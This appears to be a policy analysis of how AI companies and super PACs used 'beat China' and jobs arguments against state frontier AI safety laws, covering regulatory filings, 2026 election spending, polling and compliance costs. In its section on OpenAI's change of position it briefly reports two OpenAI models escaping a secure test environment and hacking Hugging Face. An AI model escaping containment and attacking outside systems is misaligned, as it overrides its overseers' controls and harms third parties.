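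In its copyright request, OpenAI asked the government to protect the training of models on copyrighted material under fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. If Chinese developers had free access to data and American companies did not, Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". *America crafts an AI action plan*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, called it absurd to suggest that America would immediately lose if it had to pay for licenses. OpenAI had not estimated what licenses would cost, or how much worse a model would be without the unlicensed material. Copyright law is not a safety rule, but the reasoning is the same as before: Chinese companies will ignore a law, so American companies should be free of it.

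On jobs, Lehane wrote that OpenAI's infrastructure proposals would create and support "hundreds of thousands of jobs". He gave no source or time period, and did not separate construction jobs from operations jobs. He used the claim to support requests for tax credits, faster permits and new transmission lines, and it had nothing to do with state safety laws. Even if the number is right, it isn't evidence that a safety rule would reduce employment.

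### The October submission

OpenAI wrote to OSTP again on October 27, 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53, but the company's main worry about China was electricity. Lehane (2025) reported that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51, and called the difference an "electron gap". He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, along with tax credits for data centers and their suppliers, quicker environmental reviews, and money to train workers.

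Lehane attributed delays in building data centers mostly to shortages and permits. Companies often had to wait more than two years for critical grid equipment, and one transmission line in the Midwest had taken 13 years to complete. OpenAI still wanted Congress to preempt state frontier safety laws for companies that worked with CAISI, again arguing that a patchwork of laws might weaken American leadership. But Lehane did not list those laws among the causes of delay, and he welcomed state experiments on child safety and AI education.

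This submission gives more specific labor figures but no count of jobs. An analysis that OpenAI commissioned found that the company's building plans for the next five years would need about 20 percent of the existing workforce in skilled trades such as specialized electricians and mechanics. OpenAI's internal analysis found that the first $1 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure could add more than 5 percent to GDP growth over three years. Lehane didn't explain the method behind either figure.

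The 20 percent figure is an estimate of how many workers the projects would use, not how many jobs they would add overall. Lehane presented the shortage as a chance for Americans to train for good jobs. He may be right, but we can't calculate the gain in employment without knowing how many new workers would enter the trades.

### What Google, Meta and Anthropic asked for

Other companies answered the same White House request, and their proposals for winning the race often contradicted one another.

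Google (2025) mentioned China by name only in a passage about patents. Its argument relied instead on a "global AI competition" in which the American lead was not assured. Google asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models, and said developers should not be responsible when customers misuse a model. It opposed disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets or help attackers, and wanted export controls that didn't put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies.

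Google supported some testing. It wanted the Commerce Department to develop voluntary evaluations, and it proposed that a developer whose home government had tested a model should be able to sell it in allied countries without repeating the test. This proposal is more useful than the usual complaint about burdens, because it would reduce the time companies spend on testing without eliminating it.

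Meta was mainly concerned with open models, whose weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) anyone can download. According to extracts that Platformer published, Meta wrote that export controls on these models would take the United States out of the race and let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. Platformer pointed out that Meta did not mention that researchers had used its own open model, Llama, to build applications for the Chinese military.

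Anthropic (2025) wanted the government to restrict exports of certain model weights, which is close to what Meta warned against. It also asked for tighter controls on chips, including a ban on selling China the H20, a chip designed for that market. It wanted a lower limit on how many advanced chips buyers in many countries could order without review, which was then 1,700 chips, worth about $40 million. Google saw existing export rules as a threat to American competitiveness.

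Anthropic also used DeepSeek to argue for more government testing. It reported that R1 had answered most of the questions Anthropic asked about making biological weapons, even when the questions were clearly malicious. Anthropic said the government should therefore be able to quickly test powerful models from any country. It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, and said the law should require developers to test their models if there was evidence of critical risks to national security.

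Anthropic cited more evidence for its claims about AI risks than OpenAI did, but five of its seven footnotes cite its own publications or an essay by its chief executive. It asserted that chip controls had held China back but did not estimate by how much. According to Just Security's comparison of the submissions, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told OSTP that the controls hurt American firms "without meaningfully slowing China's progress".

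Each company's plan for beating China suited its business. Google sells cloud services abroad, Meta gave away its weights, and OpenAI trained on copyrighted text. Anthropic sold access to closed models, so it had little to lose from controls on chips and weights. Its support for required testing is partly an exception because the rule would apply to Anthropic too, though it was already running similar tests voluntarily. A company's interest doesn't make its argument wrong. But the companies used concern about China to support very different requests, so saying that the United States must win does little to settle whether a particular rule is a good idea.

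Platformer also noticed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to support policies they had wanted before the company became well known. Meta, for example, told a federal agency in a 2024 filing that restricting open models would let other countries take the lead, according to The Decoder's *Meta continues to advocate for open source AI*.

Anthropic warned that companies might move abroad, but it blamed a shortage of electricity, not safety rules. It expected training a single frontier model to require about five gigawatts by 2027, and it asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by then. Google likewise called a potential lack of new energy supply the "core constraint" on AI infrastructure in the near term. These filings provide little support for the jobs argument, because the companies that build or rent data centers were worried about electricity instead.

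Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, came closer to the usual case against safety rules. It supported preemption and asked the government to avoid "onerous compliance burdens that slow innovation". As evidence, it cited companies' struggles with many different state privacy laws. That experience is relevant, but privacy laws affect far more businesses than frontier safety laws do.

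### Letters on state bills

The clearest prediction that companies would leave is in a letter about SB 1047 that OpenAI (2024) sent to the bill's sponsor, state Senator Scott Wiener, on August 21, 2024, a week before the legislature's final vote. The company supported some of the bill's aims but said the federal government should handle national security risks such as biological weapons. It argued that state agencies would compete with federal ones for a small number of experts, and that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China".

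OpenAI also warned in the letter that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. It quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". OpenAI did not estimate how many people or companies would leave. It mentioned job creation only when suggesting that states help build data centers and power plants.

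Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so moving away to avoid it made no sense, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. This is a strong answer to the threat of relocation, but it doesn't answer Lofgren's other point. A company could still escape the law by refusing to serve California, though it would lose customers in the most populous state. If some engineers did leave, most might go only as far as Texas or Washington. In that case, California would lose their jobs and taxes, but the United States would not have fallen behind China.

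In a letter to Newsom a year later, while SB 53 was pending, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit from "regulations that burden their US competitors with inconsistent standards". He also praised AI for bringing California jobs and revenue, and warned against a liability regime that would push startups out of the state. The next day, OpenAI (2025) published a summary that asked readers to imagine winning the Space Race if state rules had impeded work on the transistor.

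The letter undercuts its own warning. Lehane wrote that OpenAI intended to sign the European code, and that the code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. If OpenAI was going to do most of the work anyway, the California law would add little compliance delay. His worry about startups also turned out not to apply to the law's main duty, publishing a safety framework, because only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue have to do it. His best objection was that companies would have to prepare two similar but not identical sets of paperwork. Accepting one document for both would save time without making anyone less safe.

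*The U.S.’s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency bills in less than one month* reported that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and said it did so after considering the lessons of SB 1047. So two leading developers competing with the same Chinese companies took opposite sides on the bill. Anthropic probably would not have endorsed it if it had expected the law to make it lose to them.

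### How commenters cite evidence

The missing numbers in these filings fit a wider pattern. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, counted the sources that people cite in comments on federal AI policy. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets, the public files for proposed rules and requests for information, at 10 federal agencies. They kept 2,664 after removing comments shorter than two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns, and supplementary attachments.

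The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations, and tested its accuracy on about 100 comments they had annotated by hand. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Because longer comments contain more citations, they used a regression to control for comment length when comparing commenters.

Businesses gave fewer citations than every other type of commenter except individuals. Universities gave 2.4 times as many as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times, and trade associations and coalitions 1.7 times. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited roughly eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations also cited about three times as many legal sources as businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies send informal comments and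 leave the legal case to their trade associations.

Tran and colleagues describe businesses as "issue advocates", who argue for a particular policy, and civil society groups as "honest brokers", who bring in evidence that keeps more options open. These labels go further than the data allow, because the study counted citations without examining what each one supported. A campaign group could cite fifty papers that all favor its side. Businesses were also no more likely than other groups to cite their own work, and 38 organizations of several types accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. The dockets covered AI policy in general, so the study doesn't measure how well companies support their claims about safety rules in particular.

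A company can also have good evidence without citing other sources. To show that a safety test would cause a long delay, a developer could publish its own records of how long such tests have taken, which would be stronger evidence than a page of references.

The study weakens one theory of corporate influence, "information capture", in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, but it does not show that companies have little influence. Tran and colleagues caution that industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in the media, lobbying and testimony to Congress. Companies and their executives can also spend money on politics. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (2026), a critic of OpenAI's policy proposals pointed in April 2026 to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and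 spend unlimited sums on elections). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was its biggest donor.

### OpenAI's change of position

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to shield it from state rules on frontier models. Its public position changed a great deal during 2026. On June 2 it published a blueprint for a federal law based on rules that states had passed or were considering, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill in Illinois. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls this approach "reverse federalism".

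Altman then turned to the part of the China argument that one country's rules can't address. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he proposed an international forum on AI, arguing that rival powers had found ways to govern dangerous technologies together. Enforcement would be difficult because outsiders can see little of what happens when a company trains a model, whereas inspectors can visit a nuclear enrichment plant. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by mid-July the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published proposals for regulating frontier AI.

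That same month, two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The hack probably made the company more willing to accept strict rules, but it can't explain the whole change, because the blueprint came before the hack.

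OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This supports the first premise of the China argument better than anything in its 2025 filings, although OpenAI again gave no figure. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that requiring such safeguards could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that they might still be necessary. OpenAI had already paid for some of them, so a law that made its rivals pay too would remove a disadvantage for OpenAI.

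In September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one requiring independent risk assessments and another setting standards for AI auditors, according to Nair. One of the four, which OpenAI (2026) had supported in a letter to Newsom, was mainly about children's use of chatbots and has little bearing on frontier safety. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.

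OpenAI's response to its competitors' progress also began to change. In March 2025, it cited the narrowing American lead as a reason for relief from state laws. Its *AI policy window*, published in September 2026, warned that models from around the world would increasingly approach the current frontier, and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. A country whose lead will soon disappear can reasonably try to extend it, or use the time to prepare for a world in which many developers have the same capabilities.

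The China argument still applies to a call for shared standards, because Chinese developers could catch up if only American labs followed the standards. But OpenAI now accepts that development may sometimes have to slow or stop, so it is hard for the company to argue that publishing a safety plan would make the United States lose its lead.

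## The two arguments in election advertising and their effect on voters

Leading the Future, a super PAC partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and makes both the China and jobs arguments to reporters. Most of its advertising is about other things, so the election provides little evidence about whether either argument persuades voters.

### The two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Using Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings, Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that the group's network had received $125 million from Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. Other backers include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, and the AI search company Perplexity. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders,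 had advised Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the Fairshake model as building a huge fund, then using it to punish candidates who favor rules the industry opposes and reward allies in both parties.

The opposing network centers on Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger AI safeguards and states to keep their power to regulate. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up the network. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026, and Koltai puts its total at $40 million. According to Sledge, Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go toward elections. Public First Action nevertheless passed about $24 million to its super PACs. It doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell whose money that was. Some individual gifts are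 public, including $1 million that Dario Amodei gave to the network's bipartisan super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. The table shows how much money each super PAC had received from its own network, according to the filings Koltai reviewed shortly before the November election.

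| Super PAC | Network | Candidates it backs | Money received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Democrats | $20 million |
| American Mission | Leading the Future | Republicans | $20 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First | Democrats | $19.4 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Public First | Republicans | $8.2 million |

None of these names refers to AI, and the only one containing "jobs" belongs to the side that wants more regulation. The filings may also omit some of what the money bought. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint with the FEC against Think Big and American Mission. Its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accuses them of paying for goods and services through shell companies to hide how they spend their money.

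### What Leading the Future tells reporters

Leading the Future usually combines the jobs and China arguments in one sentence. When the group endorsed three House Democrats, Vlasto said its candidates would pass a national framework that "creates jobs for American workers, wins the race against China", and protects children, users and communities, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems*. All three Democrats had said that AI needs regulation, for reasons that included jobs and security. Their endorsement suggests that the group cares more about whether Congress or the states would write the rules than about whether a candidate supports any.

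The group was more specific when it announced its first target, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York State Assembly member who was running for Congress, had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's frontier safety law. Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffatt, said the law would "slow American progress and open the door for China to win", according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat*. Lonsdale said a "random legislator in New York state" wanted to "harass and slow us down, and make us lose to China", Common Dreams reported.

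These statements assert the first two premises of the China argument without estimating either effect. The jobs claim is even vaguer. Vlasto and Moffatt said that a national framework would create jobs and that laws like the RAISE Act would limit economic growth, but they didn't say which jobs would be lost under the RAISE Act.

### What the advertisements said

The first two advertisements came out together in December 2025. One supported Chris Gober, a lawyer running in a Republican primary in Texas. In the ad, American Mission called him a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight", and said he supported technology investment in Texas to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The ad never mentioned AI. American Mission spent about $372,000 airing it, and accounted for nearly half of all advertising for Gober. He won the nomination.

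Voters heard in the ad that Gober wanted to beat China, which is the aim of the China argument, and that investment would help. But the ad left out the argument that safety rules would help China win. It didn't mention such rules, so voters couldn't have drawn that conclusion from it.

Later ads had even less to do with AI. In Utah, Think Big promoted the Democrat Ben McAdams as someone who had "fought back against MAGA", although money from the same group also praised another candidate for belonging to that movement. In Illinois, Think Big's ads praised two former members of Congress for voting for the Affordable Care Act. The Public First network also ran ads on other issues. Its $1.6 million of support for Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina paid for an ad about immigration raids and holding Trump accountable, even though a proposed data center was a current issue in her district,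 according to NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates and found that the two networks' ads often didn't mention AI.

Carson told NBC News that AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind", and that voters worry more about the cost of living and corruption. Groups that care about Israel or cryptocurrency have long campaigned on other subjects for the same reason. Another reason for the AI industry may be that many voters dislike its product. The political research firm Blue Rose Research surveyed 2,716 people in March 2026 and found that 67 percent distrusted leaders who say that AI won't cause widespread job losses (*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 2026). An ad promising that AI will bring jobs would have to overcome this distrust.

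When candidate ads did mention jobs, they used language that almost any candidate could use. Wieder, writing for the Los Angeles Times, quoted an AI-funded ad that praised Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon for "fighting for local jobs".

Build American AI, a nonprofit that Leading the Future funds, ran the ads that came closest to promoting the two arguments themselves. Its online ads asked people to sign up to help the American AI industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home". Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reported that the ads had drawn 10 to 12 million views by the beginning of March 2026, for $500,000 to $600,000, and that they seemed to be the main source of the group's list of more than 500,000 supporters. The list shows that the slogans can collect email addresses for roughly a dollar each, but many of the people who signed up may have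 agreed already, and no one measured whether the ads changed the minds of the millions who saw them and didn't sign up.

None of the ads quoted in these reports promised a particular town jobs from a data center. Ads attacking data centers were much easier to find. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, searched broadcast captions and online ad libraries from July through October 2026 for terms such as "data center" and "big tech". In *The AI Election* (2026), it counted 136 races for Congress or governor with such ads, run by 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. In Alaska, for example, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola said data centers were pushing up people's bills.

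The count probably misses some ads, because the researchers couldn't monitor streaming television. It may also include ads unrelated to AI, because the search terms included "surveillance" and "online safety". The researchers paid special attention to online ads from groups such as the League of Conservation Voters, which mostly supports Democrats, and this may have inflated the ratio between the parties. Even so, many campaigns evidently thought voters would respond to criticism of data centers.

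### The race against Alex Bores

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district was the best chance to see the China argument tested on voters, because Leading the Future opposed Bores specifically over a safety law. Think Big's first ad attacked his support for state AI regulation, according to Gold in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. By February the campaign had shifted to his past work for Palantir, which supplies Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). A Think Big ad told voters that his "tech company works for ICE".

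Bores says he left Palantir because he objected to its work for ICE. Lonsdale, who co-founded the company, was backing the super PAC network that ran the ad. Jobs and Democracy PAC answered with an ad about "right-wing billionaires" trying to buy the seat. Much of the advertising was therefore about immigration and billionaires, although both networks had entered the race because of AI regulation.

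Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also sponsored the RAISE Act. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge counted slightly less from FEC records, $21.3 million for the two networks together. Both totals are over 40 percent of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all the year's primaries.

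Lasher can hardly have won because voters rejected AI regulation, since he also campaigned on AI safety and supports a moratorium on building data centers. A supporter of Leading the Future could still say that its attacks beat Bores, who had almost twice as much AI money behind him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports safety rules, thinks the attacks helped Bores. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Calvin said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks may have helped, but Bores also gained from $15 million of friendly advertising and months of campaigning. These effects can't be separated without a similar district where nobody attacked him.

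### The November results

Many industry-backed candidates did badly in the midterm elections on November 3. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Stan describes this spending as the industry's biggest bet on a competitive general election race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

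Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats, including money from both networks. Her larger totals combine AI with cryptocurrency. The day after the election, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the side those industries supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner. Most of the money came from the cryptocurrency industry, so this is weak evidence about AI and even weaker evidence about the China or jobs argument.

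Success rates are also easy to misread, because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. A Fairshake spokesman said that the cryptocurrency network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed that the network had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election in safe seats.

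Its losses are no easier to interpret. Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and in the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If Republicans lost whether their backers wanted more regulation or less, a bad year for the party explains the results better than voters' views on AI policy do. The ads also rarely mentioned safety rules, so a defeat couldn't show that voters had considered and rejected the China argument.

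The ballot measures are more relevant to the jobs argument, because voters were deciding directly on data centers. Data center supporters usually promise jobs, and in 40 places that evidently wasn't enough. But such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. The results also can't show how many more people would have voted against the data centers if nobody had mentioned jobs.

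The spending may work without persuading voters. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, told The Texas Tribune that politicians may be afraid to anger an industry with so much money to spend on future elections. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, thought the groups were mainly electing people who already agreed with them. If either is right, the China argument may matter more as a reason politicians give for their votes than as a way to persuade the public.

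### Polls on safety and China

Several pollsters have asked people to choose between AI safety and speed, and safety won by a wide margin. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent wanted development to go as fast as possible with fewer rules. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, so the sponsor is unlikely to have wanted this answer. But the question didn't mention China.

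*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which registered voters chose between developing AI carefully to manage risks and advancing rapidly "to stay ahead of countries like China". About eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten the rapid one. The polling firm Change Research made the tradeoff more explicit when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority still preferred stricter rules when the question said that these might cede the lead in AI to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*). On those terms, more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, though by a smaller margin than Democrats did.

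Americans do care about leading in AI. In a Change Research survey a year earlier, most voters wanted to keep the country's lead and slow China's progress. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 43 percent think it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, with Republicans more likely to think so (54 percent) than Democrats (34 percent). Another 34 percent of all respondents think it somewhat important.

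The same survey found that 36 percent of Americans think China is already ahead in AI, while only 12 percent think the United States is. A warning that a rule will "hand the lead to China" may therefore puzzle many people who hear it. It might also make them more anxious to catch up, but the survey didn't ask which reaction people have.

These results make it hard to claim that the public opposes safety rules because of China, but the China argument could still reduce support for them. Suppose that 80 percent of people support a rule when a poll doesn't mention China, and 60 percent support it when the poll says the rule might let China take the lead in AI. A majority supports the rule both times, but the argument has lowered support by 20 percentage points. To find that effect, a pollster would have to ask two similar groups of people different versions of the question.

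Poll results on AI policy depend heavily on wording. "Careful", for example, is an attractive word. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 people whether the government should help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits company profits, or encourage companies to outcompete the world, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Helping workers won by 58 percent to 20. Supporters of the jobs argument would reject the question's premise, because they think that leading in AI creates jobs.

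The closest polling on the jobs argument is about local data centers. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters online in June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. When the choice was between banning data centers locally and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban and 21 percent chose to allow them. When the alternative was data centers with AI guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38 percent, and 47 percent chose the guardrails option.

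This complicates the jobs argument, which depends on the claim that safety rules discourage construction. If local opposition is stopping a project, rules that reassure the neighbors might help it get built. But the guardrails in the question included job protections, such as worker retraining, as well as safety requirements, so the 19-point fall can't be attributed to safety rules alone. People may also be less willing to accept an actual building near their homes than their poll answers suggest.

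### Experiments on persuasion

No published randomized experiment appears to have tested whether either argument changes support for an AI safety rule. Researchers could test this fairly simply by describing the same rule to all participants, telling a randomly chosen half that it would help China or eliminate local jobs, and comparing support between the two halves. Campaigns may well have done this privately.

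The closest published test of the China argument is several years old. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, reports a survey experiment in which all respondents read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some then read a short article in which a national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or a similar warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking. All respondents then rated their agreement with two statements, one favoring more investment in military AI and the other favoring cooperation with China.

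The article about staying ahead of China did little to change views on either military investment or cooperation. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. But the experiment probably understates the effect a message about China can have, because even the comparison group had just read about an arms race with China. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and its questions covered military spending and cooperation, not rules for companies at home.

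More recent experiments have studied other questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment in seven countries, including the United States and China. It randomly varied features of a proposal, such as whether regulation should be national or international, to see which ones people preferred, but it did not test arguments against having any regulation. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a randomized online experiment that ran from August to November 2026, measures support for national security policy among other outcomes, but it varies which part of their identity people think about rather than what they read about China.

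Blue Rose Research pooled experiments on more than 1,000 social media videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than other topics did. One such message promised a new job to anyone who lost theirs to AI. The result suggests that fear of losing work to AI can change how people vote, but it doesn't test the claim that safety rules destroy jobs.

The most detailed look at how people react to the China argument comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal participants used dials to record their reactions as they listened to messages for and against AI safety rules. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants found many of the claims in the case against the rules, about health, food and the economy, unbelievable. China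 was a more serious concern, and some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same.

Focus groups are too small and too carefully steered to show how common that worry is, and Engagious was looking for the best way to argue for safety rules. Still, most of the men who raised the worry wanted a binding international agreement, not a United States without rules.

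## How much time and money a safety rule costs a developer

The China argument starts from the premise that safety rules slow American developers. Whether a rule does so depends on how the required work fits with what a developer already does before releasing a model, so the answer varies a lot by type of rule.

### Measuring the delay

Compliance delay is the time a rule adds beyond what the developer would have needed anyway. If a law requires 30 days of outside testing, and the company is still setting up servers and running its own checks for the first 20, the law adds 10 days. If the testers had to wait until the company had finished everything else, it would add 30.

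Safety testing can run alongside development without delaying it only if the two don't need the same people and equipment. A test that occupies engineers who would otherwise be building the next model will delay that model. Tests also use computing power, which developers rarely have to spare.

The delay also depends on what the rule holds up. In another invented example, a developer finishes a new model every six months, and a rule adds 10 days between finishing a model and selling it. If work on the next model continues in the meantime, every model reaches customers 10 days late. If the rule instead holds up work on each new model by 10 days, the delays accumulate, and the fifth model arrives 50 days late. The case against a rule that affects only releases is therefore weaker than the case against one that affects how developers use their models internally.

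### Publishing plans and reporting incidents

A safety plan under SB 53 describes a company's general methods, so its safety staff and lawyers can write it long before any particular model is ready. They must review it at least once a year and update it within 30 days of a material change, according to the National Law Review.

Developers must also publish a report on each new model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, requires developers to publish the report before or when they release the model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says that developers that already disclose this information in system cards or model cards would comply with SB 53. For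 those companies, the duty adds little beyond a legal check of a document they already planned to publish.

Large developers must also report the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and whether outside evaluators took part. A company that would otherwise have skipped the assessments could spend considerable time on them, so the law is likely to slow careless developers more than careful ones.

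California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York gives them 72 hours, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Reporting comes at a bad time because the engineers who understand what went wrong are also the ones trying to fix it, but it doesn't delay a release.

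Complying with these two laws should therefore add almost no delay for the leading developers. This is hard to confirm from release dates since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, because developers change their schedules for many reasons. Anthropic, for example, has voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models. A company that believed the law had delayed a model could publish the date the model was otherwise ready for release and the date the company finished the required documents.

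### Outside testing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party evaluation of a developer's systems and practices, together with verification of its safety and security claims. The auditors need deep, secure access to information that isn't public, so company staff have to spend time arranging it and answering questions.

Auditors can examine a company's security or internal procedures at any time. Testing what a model can do is harder to schedule, because its abilities may change until training ends. Testers can practice on earlier versions, but they still have to test the final one.

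Amodei's November plan includes a way to shorten this last step. He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organizations, and he also wants evaluators with "employee-like access" to work inside AI companies, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Evaluators who had followed a model through training wouldn't need weeks to learn how it worked. But the plan would also require a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, according to the summary in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). A developer might therefore have to wait at more points, and some of those waits would delay the next model.

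The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo about a draft of the European Union's AI Act, gives some of the most detailed figures for the work of complying. The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter requirements, assumed that five extra staff would spend three months on internal evaluations of each model. It assumed more time for larger models, up to 5.3 months for one trained with 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California later used to define a frontier model.

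A frontier developer can easily afford five people's salaries, but 5.3 months is a significant amount of time. If the team could start only after training ended, and the company had no other work to finish, the evaluations would delay release by almost half a year. If the team worked during training, the evaluations might add only a few days. The Future Society estimated money and didn't say how much of the evaluation work would overlap with other work, so its low cost figures don't show that the delay would be short.

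It also budgeted for a second outside evaluation in case the model failed the first. A failure could cause the longest delays, because the company would have to fix the model and then test it again. That delay serves the rule's purpose if the testers found a real danger, but it is wasted if they raised a false alarm. A fair estimate of how much time and money a testing rule takes would need to account for how often each of these happens.

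### Approval before release

An approval rule adds the time officials take to decide, which a developer can't shorten by hiring more people. The company can prepare for launch and work on its next model while it waits. But under the SAFE AI Act, the government would have to test a model before the company's own staff could use it, so a slow review might delay research as well as sales.

Medicines are the usual comparison for this kind of rule. Abiri reports that the median time the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in recent years. The reform let the agency charge companies fees to pay for reviewers. Abiri presents this as good news about regulation, and it does show that funding and fixed deadlines shorten reviews a great deal. But 9.9 months would still be a very long wait for a frontier model,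 and it doesn't include the clinical trials before the review.

Since 2023 the Chinese government has required a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI model to the public. Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while regulators completed its assessment. Abiri writes that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once officials had standardized the documentation, and by March 2025 the government had registered 346 AI services.

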